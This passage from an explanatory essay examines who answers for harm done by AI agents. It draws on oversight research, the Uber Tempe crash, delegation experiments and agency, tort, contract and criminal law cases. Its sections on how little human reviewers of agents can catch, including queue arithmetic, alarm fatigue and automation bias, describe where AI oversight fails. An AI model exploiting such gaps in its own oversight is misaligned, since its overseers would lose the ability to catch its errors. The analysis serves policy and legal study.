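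Many companies haven't named anyone. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* cites a 2025 survey by Asana, which sells work-management software. A third of the 2,025 office workers it surveyed in the US and UK did not know whom to contact about a problem with AI. The same article cites a Wharton report in which a third of enterprises had no individual accountable for AI. Asana has an interest in such findings, but naming someone takes little effort, and an employee who notices a strange refusal needs to know whom to tell.

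### The moral crumple zone

Naming a responsible person can also make accountability worse, because that person may take the blame for a system they had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a moral crumple zone, comparing some human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest human protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Elish drew the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, after which the public focused on the operators' mistakes.

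On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking when Uber's software was driving, and had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

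Vasquez had been looking down instead of at the road, and prosecutors said she was streaming a television show on her phone. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, its poor supervision of operators, and its failure to address people's tendency to stop paying attention to machines that usually work.

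Prosecutors charged only one of them. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging Uber. Another charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez was partly to blame, since watching the road was her job and nothing prevented her from doing it. That makes the case a less clear example of Elish's idea, but a more typical one. The person in a crumple zone has often made some mistake, which makes it easy to stop looking for anyone else's. Vasquez had no say in how the software classified pedestrians, whether the brakes worked or how many people sat in the car.

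The refund manager could end up in the same position. If she had 900 decisions to approve by Friday and approved them without reading them, she made a mistake. The retailer could discipline her for it without changing the policy, the deadline or the vendor's workers.

### Rules that require a human

Many laws and policies try to make automated decisions safe by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and made two objections. First, the evidence suggests that people mostly can't do the oversight required, such as spotting a bad recommendation and overruling it. Second, the policies appear to solve the problem, so they help to legitimise systems that agencies shouldn't be using, and they shift the blame for failures to front-line staff.

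Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency that wants to use an algorithm. The agency would first have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should be able to review both. Under the same rule, the retailer would plant some wrong refusals among the claims and count how many the manager catches. If she catches 3 out of 20, the retailer can't rely on her review as a safeguard.

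Poor oversight is better than none if everything else stays the same. But customers may be worse off than with no reviewer if a retailer, counting on human review, hands over decisions it would otherwise have kept or skips the trial run.

Little of the research on oversight would settle this. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that researchers often call for human oversight without stating who should review what, on what evidence, and with what power to overrule. For most accountability mechanisms, the studies offered arguments rather than measurements.

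### How many agents one person can watch

In management research, the span of control is the number of subordinates one manager can supervise effectively. Tomašev and colleagues apply the term to AI agents and ask how many a human expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. They give no number, because the answer depends on the goal, the field and how serious a mistake would be.

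One person can quickly run out of time to review agents' actions. Suppose 30 agents each take 20 actions an hour, and the system sends 5% of those 600 actions to one reviewer. The reviewer then has to make 30 decisions an hour, which allows two minutes for each with no breaks.

Two minutes might be enough to check a date, but not to read a customer's letters, look up the delivery and decide whether a coat was already torn when it arrived. At these rates, each agent produces one case an hour, so one person can cover as many agents as the number of cases they can review in an hour.

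| Time needed per case | Agents covered with no breaks | Agents covered at 45 minutes of review an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 30 | 22 |
| 5 minutes | 12 | 9 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 4 |

Even the first row is optimistic, since cases don't arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly two minutes, the reviewer has no time to catch up after a busy spell, and the queue tends to keep growing. If she cuts the time per case to 1 minute 48 seconds, a case will wait about eight minutes on average before she starts on it. A manager who sees the queue growing will probably either hurry the reviewer or send her fewer cases.

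The other 570 actions an hour go through unseen. If one in 100 of those is wrong, nearly six errors an hour go through even if the reviewer makes no mistakes. If the system sent her only the cases that workers were unsure about, she wouldn't see the wrongly refused refunds, because the two workers counting from the order date had no doubts about them.

### Tired and trusting reviewers

People also get worse at reviewing when most of what they review is fine. The best-known example is alarm fatigue in hospitals, where staff who hear constant false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Barbara Drew and colleagues counted more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days in one hospital's intensive care units. They checked over 12,000 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89% were false.

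Someone who reviews agents' work learns a similar lesson. If 28 of her 30 cases each hour need no change, approving everything is correct 93% of the time and lets her finish work earlier.

The opposite problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when there is good reason to doubt it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from a chatbot. Half the doctors received sound advice, and the others received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%. All the doctors had recently completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, so a course on its limitations is unlikely to be enough to prevent the bias. The study was small, though, and written cases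 lack clues a doctor gets from a patient.

Relying on a machine may also weaken the skill a supervisor needs. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so another change over the same period may explain the drop. If the effect is real, a refund manager who stops deciding claims herself may gradually become less able to tell when an agent has got one wrong.

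How people use an AI system can affect how much of the judgement stays with them. ITPro describes a ten-month trial in which 45 security analysts asked GPT-4 more than 3,000 questions. They asked for a recommendation in only 4% of them. Most of the others were requests to explain technical data or tidy up text, so the analysts still made the judgements themselves. Some analysts used the tool less after a single error or refusal, so reviewers can also trust a system too little. The account comes largely from the company that ran the trial, and analysts who ask their own questions have an easier job than a reviewer working through a queue.

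### Appointing someone to take the blame

This section has so far assumed that the company names a person in good faith. But a company can also use an intermediary to shift blame to somebody else, and two laboratory studies with people show how well this works.

In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber report three experiments in which participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired another participant as an agent to decide for them. The agents competed to be hired. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. The participants hiring could keep choosing agents who shared little, without having to order them to do so.

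In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher studied who gets punished. In each group of four participants, one decision-maker could either choose between two ways of dividing a sum of money or pass the choice to a second participant.

| | Decision-maker | Second participant | Each of the two recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair division | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unfair division | 9 | 9 | 1 |

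Afterwards, a recipient could pay to reduce the others' earnings. When the decision-maker chose the unfair division, recipients directed most of the punishment at them. When the decision-maker passed the choice on and the second participant chose the unfair division, recipients directed most of it at the second participant, although the decision-maker still had their 9 points. Decision-makers seem to have expected this, because they passed the choice on much more often when recipients could punish.

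Both studies used small sums and strangers, whereas a manager has a reputation to protect over years. They also used human intermediaries, who could keep money and lose it. Nobody can take anything from an AI agent, and it isn't clear whom people would be angry with instead. It might be the person who delegated, or whichever employee answers the phone. Köbis and colleagues found that people cheat more when they can give a machine a vague goal, so people are still tempted to delegate when the delegate is software.

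This is a reason to be suspicious of how a company chooses its named person. If the executive who bought the system decides that a junior manager will answer for it, he keeps the savings while the manager takes the punishment. It would be better to name someone who has the power to delay the system or turn it off, and to record who appointed them.

### When it is fair to hold the named person to account

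Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, argue that oversight means something only if the responsible person has the information, authority and time to stop or correct an action before it does harm. The Polish findings suggest adding competence. For the refund manager, these conditions would mean the following:

- **Information.** She sees how the workers read the policy and which claims depend on that reading. A message that 900 claims are done isn't enough.
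- **Authority.** She can stop the job, change the instructions and move the deadline without first persuading the person who set it.
- **Time.** The number of cases she has to review fits the hours she has, at the speed a careful person needs.
- **Competence.** She knows the refund rules and still decides some claims herself, and she has seen examples of how the agents fail.

According to the FCA's review, firms should specify the overseer's task, what information they will receive, when they can step in, how the firm records their objections, and how problems reach someone more senior. A record of objections could protect the manager. If she wrote on Monday that Friday was too soon and her director overruled her, the director should answer for the missing trial.

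The same goes for the other conditions. Whoever appointed her without giving her enough time or authority is responsible for that, much as the conference chair in Jiang and Naumov's example is responsible for the paper that had no reviewer. She could still be the right person to explain the refusals to customers, as long as nobody treats her explanation as an admission of fault.

### Why agents are harder to answer for than staff

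A manager with 30 clerks also couldn't check every decision, and we would still expect her to answer for the department. She can do that partly because the clerks have their own reasons to be careful. They want to keep their jobs and get a good reference, and in a bank the conduct rules apply to almost all of them personally. Some will tell her that a rule makes no sense, if only to avoid blame later. The British reforms would end certification, one of the checks on staff below the senior managers, but would keep the conduct rules.

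Agents have no career to protect, and no fine or dismissal can hurt them. If the retailer replaces a worker agent that misread the policy with another that has the same model and instructions, the new one will probably misread it too. Training can make a model more careful, but the vendor or the developer controls the training, and the manager usually doesn't.

Running many copies of one agent can make a supervisor's job harder or easier. A clerk who counts from the wrong date gets only her own files wrong, but a misreading shared by every copy of an agent can spoil all of their files within hours. But 30 copies doing the same work may be easier to supervise than five agents doing different jobs, because a supervisor who finds a mistake in one copy knows where to look in the rest and can fix them all by correcting one instruction. Counting agents is therefore a misleading way to measure a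 supervisor's span of control, and it would be more useful to count the different kinds of decision the agents make.

The correction reaches every copy only if the manager can change the instructions. She could call a meeting to explain the rule to clerks, but with agents she may have to file a request with the vendor and wait. If all she can do in the meantime is approve or reject one refund at a time, she has less control over 30 agents than she had over 30 clerks.

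## Legal rules for acting through others and causing harm together

When a retailer's clerk wrongly refuses a refund, the customer can claim against the retailer without finding out which clerk it was, because the clerk acted for the retailer. Judges developed rules like this over centuries for people and companies. Most of these rules assume that whoever acts can agree to do a job and owe duties while doing it.

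The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main rules for the United States. The Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes restatements that summarise judge-made law. American courts often follow them but don't have to. English law has similar rules on authority but its own tests for employers' liability, causation and corporate crime.

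### Why an AI agent isn't an agent in law

Under section 1.01 of the Restatement, agency arises when a principal and an agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under their control. An AI agent can't meet this definition. Kolt (2026) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that an agent must be a "person", meaning an individual, organisation or other body able to hold rights and incur obligations. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, add that software can't consent.

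A human agent also owes the principal loyalty and care, and the principal can sue if the agent breaks those duties. An AI agent cannot owe these duties, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that they must pass to someone else, such as the company that deploys the agent.

Courts can instead treat the software as a tool. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, calls a computer program the "instrumentality" of the person who uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. If a retailer's refund program pays the wrong customer, the law treats the payment as the retailer's own. DeMott applies this even to unexpected malfunctions. An employer can escape liability when an employee goes off on a "frolic" of their own, but a user can't use that defense for a program.

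*Machines Without Principals* takes the opposite view, using the example of HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The article argues that HAL was no one's agent once it defied its instructions, so the law may need some other basis for liability. DeMott's approach seems better for victims, because otherwise a company could disown its software when the software had behaved worst.

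But a typewriter usually has one user at a time. The retailer gave the refund workers their task, while the vendor built them and may also run them. The instrumentality rule doesn't determine whether the retailer or the vendor is the user.

### Authority in a chain of agents

An agent has *actual authority* when they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants them to act as they do. This authority can be implied as well as stated. In an example from Desai and Riedl, an employer tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for a courier, although other couriers cost $100 and $75. The employer was in a hurry and set no limit, so the assistant probably had implied authority to spend the $150.

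A court can't easily establish what a refund worker believed, but it could ask what a reasonable person would have believed after reading the same text. Kolt cites a proposal by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin to judge AI agents by objective standards of this kind.

*Apparent authority* protects outsiders. It exists when an outsider reasonably believes that somebody has authority, and the belief comes from something the principal did. DeMott describes two American cases that mark its limits:

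- In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a man ordered old railway cars using an email address at Recovery Express, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. The seller couldn't recover the money from Recovery Express, because giving somebody an email address doesn't show that they can buy railway cars for the company.
- In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), a record company's agent hired singers on the normal terms, although his instructions allowed him to offer only conditional pay. The company was bound, since the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual limit.

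A customer promised a refund on the retailer's own website is in much the same position as the singers. A supplier that has only a worker's message claiming that the manager approved an order is closer to the seller of the railway cars. Reid and colleagues found that receiving agents tend to assume such approval. A human seller who made that assumption would bear the risk of being wrong.

A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which is called *ratification*, and the act then counts as authorised from the start. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* takes its definition of the term from section 4.01. Suppose the workers start offering vouchers instead of refunds, and the manager finds out but lets them continue because it saves money. A law-firm article on Mondaq explains that a principal who knowingly accepts the benefits of an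 unauthorised act may be treated as having authorised it. If nobody tells the manager about the vouchers, she has not ratified the offers. But if the workers are the retailer's tools, the customer may not need ratification, because the offer was the retailer's act from the start.

The rules on *subagents* only partly fit a delegation chain. Under section 3.15, an agent needs authority to appoint a subagent and is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Kolt explains that this authority usually comes from something the principal said or did, or from an emergency in which the agent can't reach the principal. A retailer that buys an orchestrator knowing that it starts workers has presumably agreed to those workers, but may not have agreed to one of them passing customers' letters to another company's agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats delegation to an agent that already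 exists as a separate case, which depends on whether somebody authorised the handover.

The part of section 3.15 on responsibility can't apply to an AI orchestrator, because an orchestrator can't be held responsible to anyone for its workers. In a chain of human contractors, the retailer could sue the contractor it hired, who could then sue the subcontractor. With an orchestrator, the retailer has to turn to the vendor, and what it can recover will depend largely on their contract.

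### Employers, contractors and duties that nobody can hand over

Under *vicarious liability*, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Section 7.07 of the Restatement defines an employee as an agent whose way of working the principal controls or has the right to control.

Vicarious liability doesn't usually cover independent contractors in the United States or England. In *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank wasn't vicariously liable for a doctor accused of sexually assaulting job applicants he examined for the bank, because he was in business for himself. American courts make exceptions for some dangerous work, and a company can be liable for its own carelessness in choosing a contractor.

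According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* rules out vicarious liability for an AI tool. Such liability depends on another person's wrong, and a tool isn't a person. Judged by control alone, an AI refund worker looks more like an employee than a contractor, since somebody else writes its instructions and can stop it at any moment. An employer can still be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, whose views don't bind the courts but are likely to influence them.

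This could leave some victims worse off. Suppose a customer asks whether her heater is on a recall list, and a clerk carelessly tells her it isn't. The heater burns down her kitchen. The retailer is liable for the clerk's carelessness however well it trained and supervised him. If an AI worker gives the same answer, then to win a negligence claim she must show that the retailer, the vendor or another person was careless. The retailer may therefore reduce its liability by replacing the clerk with software.

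Calling the worker an instrumentality doesn't solve this, because owning a tool that fails isn't in itself negligent. The result is also hard to reconcile with the purpose of agency law. In *A Theory of Agency Law*, Dalley describes that purpose as partly to stop principals from using agents to escape the consequences of their choices.

*Non-delegable duties* fill some of the gap. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the council could be liable for the contractor's negligence because it could not delegate its duty to take care of her. Such duties are rare and arise in places such as schools, prisons and care homes (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026, *New tech old law part 2*).

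The taskforce gives the example of a hospital trust that uses a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust can't avoid liability by blaming the developer, though it can ask the developer to contribute under a 1978 Act. However, the *Woodland* test depends on the contractor's negligence, so if the developer took all reasonable care and the tool still missed a tumour, courts would have to stretch the test to make the trust liable.

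A shop doesn't normally owe its customers a non-delegable duty of this kind, but the customer who was refused a refund has a simpler claim for breach of contract. The retailer promised refunds within 30 days, and a party to a contract is still bound by its promise when it has someone or something else perform it. If the 30 days run from delivery, the retailer broke that promise, and the customer doesn't have to show that anyone was careless.

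The law on animals offers another possible model for harms outside contract. Jordi Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues compare AI systems to dogs whose owners must answer for them, according to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* In England, the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species is liable for the harm it does, even without proof of fault. Applying that rule to AI agents would close the gap that vicarious liability leaves, but it would be harsh on a shop that uses refund software.

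### Two reasonable readings of one instruction

Agency law doesn't require complete instructions. A comment on section 2.02 requires an agent to infer "in a reasonable manner" what the principal wants. Kolt adds that an agent may sometimes have to ask for clarification, though asking takes the principal's time and makes delegating less worthwhile.

Suppose three clerks handled the 900 refund claims and none of them knew how the retailer normally counts the 30 days. Two count from the order and one counts from delivery. Both are reasonable readings of the policy's wording, so all three clerks may have acted within their authority, even though they treated identical customers differently. The test applies to each agent's interpretation separately and doesn't require agents of the same principal to agree, so it does little to prevent them from filling the same gap in different ways.

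The duty to seek clarification would help more. A clerk who saw both readings should probably have asked which was meant, since one question would have settled about 60 claims, but a clerk who saw only one reading had no reason to ask. An AI worker has no such duty in either case, and the customer or retailer would have to argue that the vendor was careless in building workers that rarely ask.

A clerk's reasonable reading mainly protects the clerk from the retailer's complaints. The customer's refund depends on what her contract with the retailer means.

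### Defaults that push people to disclose

Contracts leave gaps too, and courts fill them with default rules, which apply unless the parties agree on something else. Courts usually choose the rule that most parties would have wanted. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a "penalty default", a rule that at least one party wouldn't want. This gives the better-informed party a reason to share what it knows in order to avoid the rule.

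Their best-known illustration is the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854). A carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft to the engineers who were to make a new one, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to award the lost profits because the miller hadn't told the carrier that the mill would stop without the shaft. A miller who wants cover for lost profits therefore has to mention them, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

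For the refund policy, a penalty default might start the 30 days on whichever date suits the customer, unless the policy names one. The retailer could avoid this by adding two words. English law already has a similar rule in section 69 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which gives an ambiguous term in a consumer contract the meaning most favourable to the consumer. American courts often read an unclear term against whoever drafted it. The customer who claimed 27 days after delivery should win under either rule. She would probably also win under the usual approach, as most people would want to see the goods before the 30 days start.

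Dividing the cost between the retailer and the vendor is harder because only the retailer knows how it counts the days, and only the vendor knows that its workers tend to guess. A default rule that made the vendor pay for wrong guesses would push it to disclose that they guess. The retailer would then have a reason to explain its policy properly, and it would be fair to make the retailer pay if it didn't.

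Penalty defaults work only on people who notice the gap. The retailer's staff counted from delivery out of habit and may never have considered that anyone would count differently. Eric Posner, another American legal scholar, has argued that contract law contains no true penalty defaults and that the supposed examples have other explanations.

### When causes overlap

To win a negligence claim in the United States or England, a claimant normally has to show that the harm wouldn't have happened without the defendant's carelessness. This test doesn't work when several causes overlap.

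Bishop and Richards-Gaskin report an example from the UK taskforce in which two waste plants, one staffed by people and the other run by an AI system, negligently release equal amounts of waste and together push a river's pollution over a threshold. Each plant seems to have caused the harm in the ordinary sense, since the river would have stayed below the threshold without it. But if a third plant does the same and any two are enough to cross the threshold, each plant has the same excuse as the three factories in Jiang and Naumov's example, that the threshold would have been crossed without it.

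Where no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause the harm, English courts can ask whether each defendant made a *material contribution* to it. Mishcon de Reya reports that courts have mainly used this test in industrial disease and clinical negligence claims, and that the taskforce sees no reason in principle why it couldn't apply to AI. The test could help where a product needs two approvals to go on sale, three vendors each supply a careless checker, and all three checkers approve a dangerous one. But it covers only people and companies that breached a duty, so it won't help if nobody was careless.

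### When nobody can tell whose mistake it was

A different problem arises when only one party caused the harm and the evidence doesn't show which one. Three cases deal with this differently.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired shotguns towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The Supreme Court of California held each of the two liable unless he could prove that he hadn't caused the injury. One of its reasons was that defendants are often better placed than the injured person to explain what happened. This reason applies even more strongly to companies that run AI agents, because they decide what the logs record. But the rule applies only when every defendant was careless.

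*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), also from California, concerned DES, a drug that women took during pregnancy. Some of their daughters later developed cancer. Around 200 companies had made the drug, and Judith Sindell couldn't identify the one that made her mother's. The court allowed claims against companies that together had a substantial share of the market, and each would pay according to its share.

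In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers exposed them to it. Medical science couldn't show which exposure had caused the disease. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. In 2006 it ruled that each employer had to pay only its own share, but Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma within months.

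The Law Gazette reports that a speaker cited mesothelioma claims as evidence that English courts can handle difficult questions of causation in AI cases. The comparison is inexact because a vendor can record which agent approved a product, whereas no employer could have recorded which asbestos fibre would cause a cancer. Courts might therefore be less willing to make an exception to the usual causation rules for AI, but they would have good reason to hold a missing log against the company that should have kept it.

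### Dividing a loss of $90,000

Suppose the retailer uses agents from vendors A, B and C to check products against safety recalls. One agent approves a recalled heater, which causes a fire that costs a café $90,000. The records don't show which vendor's agent it was, and all three vendors had tested their agents carelessly. Leaving aside the retailer's own liability, suppose a court would put half the fault on A, a third on B and a sixth on C. Their market shares are 20%, 50% and 30%. B is insolvent and can pay nothing.

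| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | The café bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $67,500 | $0 | $22,500 | $0 |
| Proportionate liability, by fault | $45,000 | $0 | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| Market-share liability | $18,000 | $0 | $27,000 | $45,000 |

Under *joint and several liability*, the café can collect the whole $90,000 from either A or C. The one that pays can recover part of it from the other. The first row shows the result if they split B's missing $30,000 in the same 3:1 ratio as their own fault. If A went bankrupt too, C would pay everything, despite being only a sixth at fault. Joint and several liability is the normal English rule when several parties are liable for the same damage, but many American states have restricted it. California keeps it for economic losses but not for harms such as pain and suffering.

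Under *proportionate liability*, each vendor pays only for its own share of the fault, so the café cannot recover B's share. New South Wales uses this rule for many negligence claims about economic loss or property damage. The third row follows *Sindell* as the Supreme Court of California clarified it in 1988, with each company paying no more than its market share.

Joint liability suits a delegation chain fairly well. The retailer, vendor and developer deal with one another, directly or through a chain of contracts, so they have some chance to check that the others are solvent or insured, while an injured outsider has no such chance. Joint liability is harsher on A and C, which compete with B and had no say in how B ran its business.

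Dividing liability by market share suits AI agents less well than it suited DES. The companies in *Sindell* made the drug to the same formula, so a bigger share of sales meant a bigger share of the risk. AI agents differ in how often they make mistakes. Suppose A's agent wrongly approved 4% of recalled products and B's and C's approved 1%, and each agent's share of the checks matched its company's market share. There would be a 50% chance that A's agent had approved the heater, though A had only 20% of the market, compared with 31% for B's and 19% for C's. A court with reliable error rates would do better to take them into account.

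### Facts that no single person knows

Some offences require knowledge, and a company's knowledge may be scattered among its staff. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank had to report cash transactions above that amount but didn't report these. The trial judge told the jury to add up what the employees knew, so that if one knew one part of the reporting rules and a colleague knew another, the bank knew both. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction, reasoning that companies divide up knowledge and shouldn't benefit from doing so. The jury also had to find that the bank broke the law wilfully.

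Other American courts have been more cautious about this *collective knowledge* doctrine. In 2010, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the government combine what different employees innocently knew to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims.

English criminal law took a narrower approach. In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass* (1971), a shop advertised cheap washing powder after the reduced packs had run out, because its manager hadn't checked the shelves. Tesco had a defence if the mistake was another person's and the company had taken proper precautions. The House of Lords accepted this defence because a store manager wasn't the company's "directing mind" and so counted as another person. The approach made large companies harder to convict than small ones, whose directors are more likely to be involved in everything.

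Parliament has since relaxed the test. A 2023 Act made companies liable for economic crimes by their senior managers, and the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this to all offences, as HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability* explains. The new rule took effect on 29 June 2026 and covers senior managers acting within their actual or apparent authority, according to Chambers' *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Whether somebody is a senior manager depends on their role, so a company can't avoid liability by giving them a modest title, according to Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

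Under the reform, one senior manager must still commit the offence, so prosecutors can't add together what several people knew. The UK has gone further for corporate manslaughter. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing 193 people, the prosecution of its operator failed because the case against any one senior person was too weak. Under a 2007 Act, a jury can instead consider how senior management organised the company's activities.

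Suppose one AI refund worker reads a page on the retailer's website promising 30 days "from delivery", while another is refusing claims by counting from the order date. Neither has both facts. If they were clerks at an American company, a prosecutor could try to argue, as in *Bank of New England*, that the company knew both because its employees did between them. But AI workers aren't employees, and text in a worker's context is more like a document in the retailer's files. The law doesn't automatically treat a company as knowing everything in its files, though the company may be careless not to look.

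The facts could reasonably be added together anyway, because the retailer chose to divide the work and an orchestrator can compare what its workers have read far more easily than a bank can have its tellers confer. However, Zhang and colleagues found that workers often don't pass on what they have read. And if every fact in every worker's context counted, a company with thousands of workers would be treated as knowing far more than anyone there could act on.

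For crimes that require knowledge or dishonesty, it would be fairer to treat a company as knowing only the facts that reached a person, or that somebody deliberately kept from reaching one. The refused customer can claim her refund without proving what the retailer knew, because a contract claim doesn't depend on it. A negligence claim requires only that the retailer should have known, which a company that never compares its workers' results will find hard to deny.

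## Court rulings, statutes and contracts on AI agents

Lawyers who write about AI agents often cite a Canadian dispute over advice from an airline's chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied in time. Air Canada refused because another page of its website ruled out applications after the trip.

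### A chatbot as part of a website

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". In his view, a chatbot is just part of a company's website, and the company is responsible for everything on it.

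Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which meant showing that Air Canada owed a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and lost money. Rivers found all of this proved without learning how the chatbot worked or why it had given the wrong answer. The airline hadn't explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

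Air Canada also gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been. Rivers assumed such evidence wouldn't have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 a flight before taxes and charges. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada relied on contract terms that it never showed the tribunal, so a better-prepared company might have had more success. The chatbot also gave only information, whereas a refund worker pays or refuses customers.

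### Vendors as agents and programmers' knowledge

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued a company that supplies hiring software. He had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools, and all of them rejected him. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let him proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Employers had allegedly let its software decide whom to reject and whom to consider further, which is a traditional part of hiring. American discrimination law covers an employer's agents as well as the employer, so under this theory both could be liable.

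The "agent" in the Workday case is the company itself, which can pay damages, not its software. In May 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants over 40. The rulings allow the claims to be tested but don't establish that Workday discriminated. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent*, a November 2026 article by the law firm Dickinson Wright, still cites the case only for letting the agent theory proceed.

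In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore court had to decide whose knowledge counts when two programs make a contract. After a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, B2C2's trading program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine wanted to undo the trades and argued that B2C2 knew they were a mistake. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the program. He hadn't known of any mistake, so the trades stood. The minority would have asked whether a reasonable trader, seeing the trades, would have recognised a gross error.

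*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), doubts that the majority's test suits language models. Suppose a supplier's agent sells 100 coats to a retailer's agent for $1 each instead of $100. Nobody who built the buyer's agent thought about coats, so a court would learn little by asking what they knew. The minority's test could still work, because the court would look at the price, but traders would be less sure that their contracts would stand.

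Two suits against OpenAI, both filed by November 2026, may lead to rulings on more serious harm by agents. Dickinson Wright reports that a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, is suing under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws over the actions of OpenAI's agents. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party.

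### California removes one excuse

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI. A defendant who developed, modified or used the AI can't argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law firm Jones Walker describes California's AB 316 as narrow. The statute doesn't make anyone strictly liable, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was partly at fault. A vendor can't defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that no reasonable vendor would have foreseen what the agent did. Matthias made a similar argument about learning machines, so AB 316 leaves most of his responsibility gap open.

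### What the European Union changed and what it dropped

The European Union has gone further for physical harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Like the 1985 directive it replaces, it makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It adds several rules that matter for AI agents:

- **Software is a product**, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt.
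- **Disclosure.** A claimant who makes a plausible case can get a court to order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
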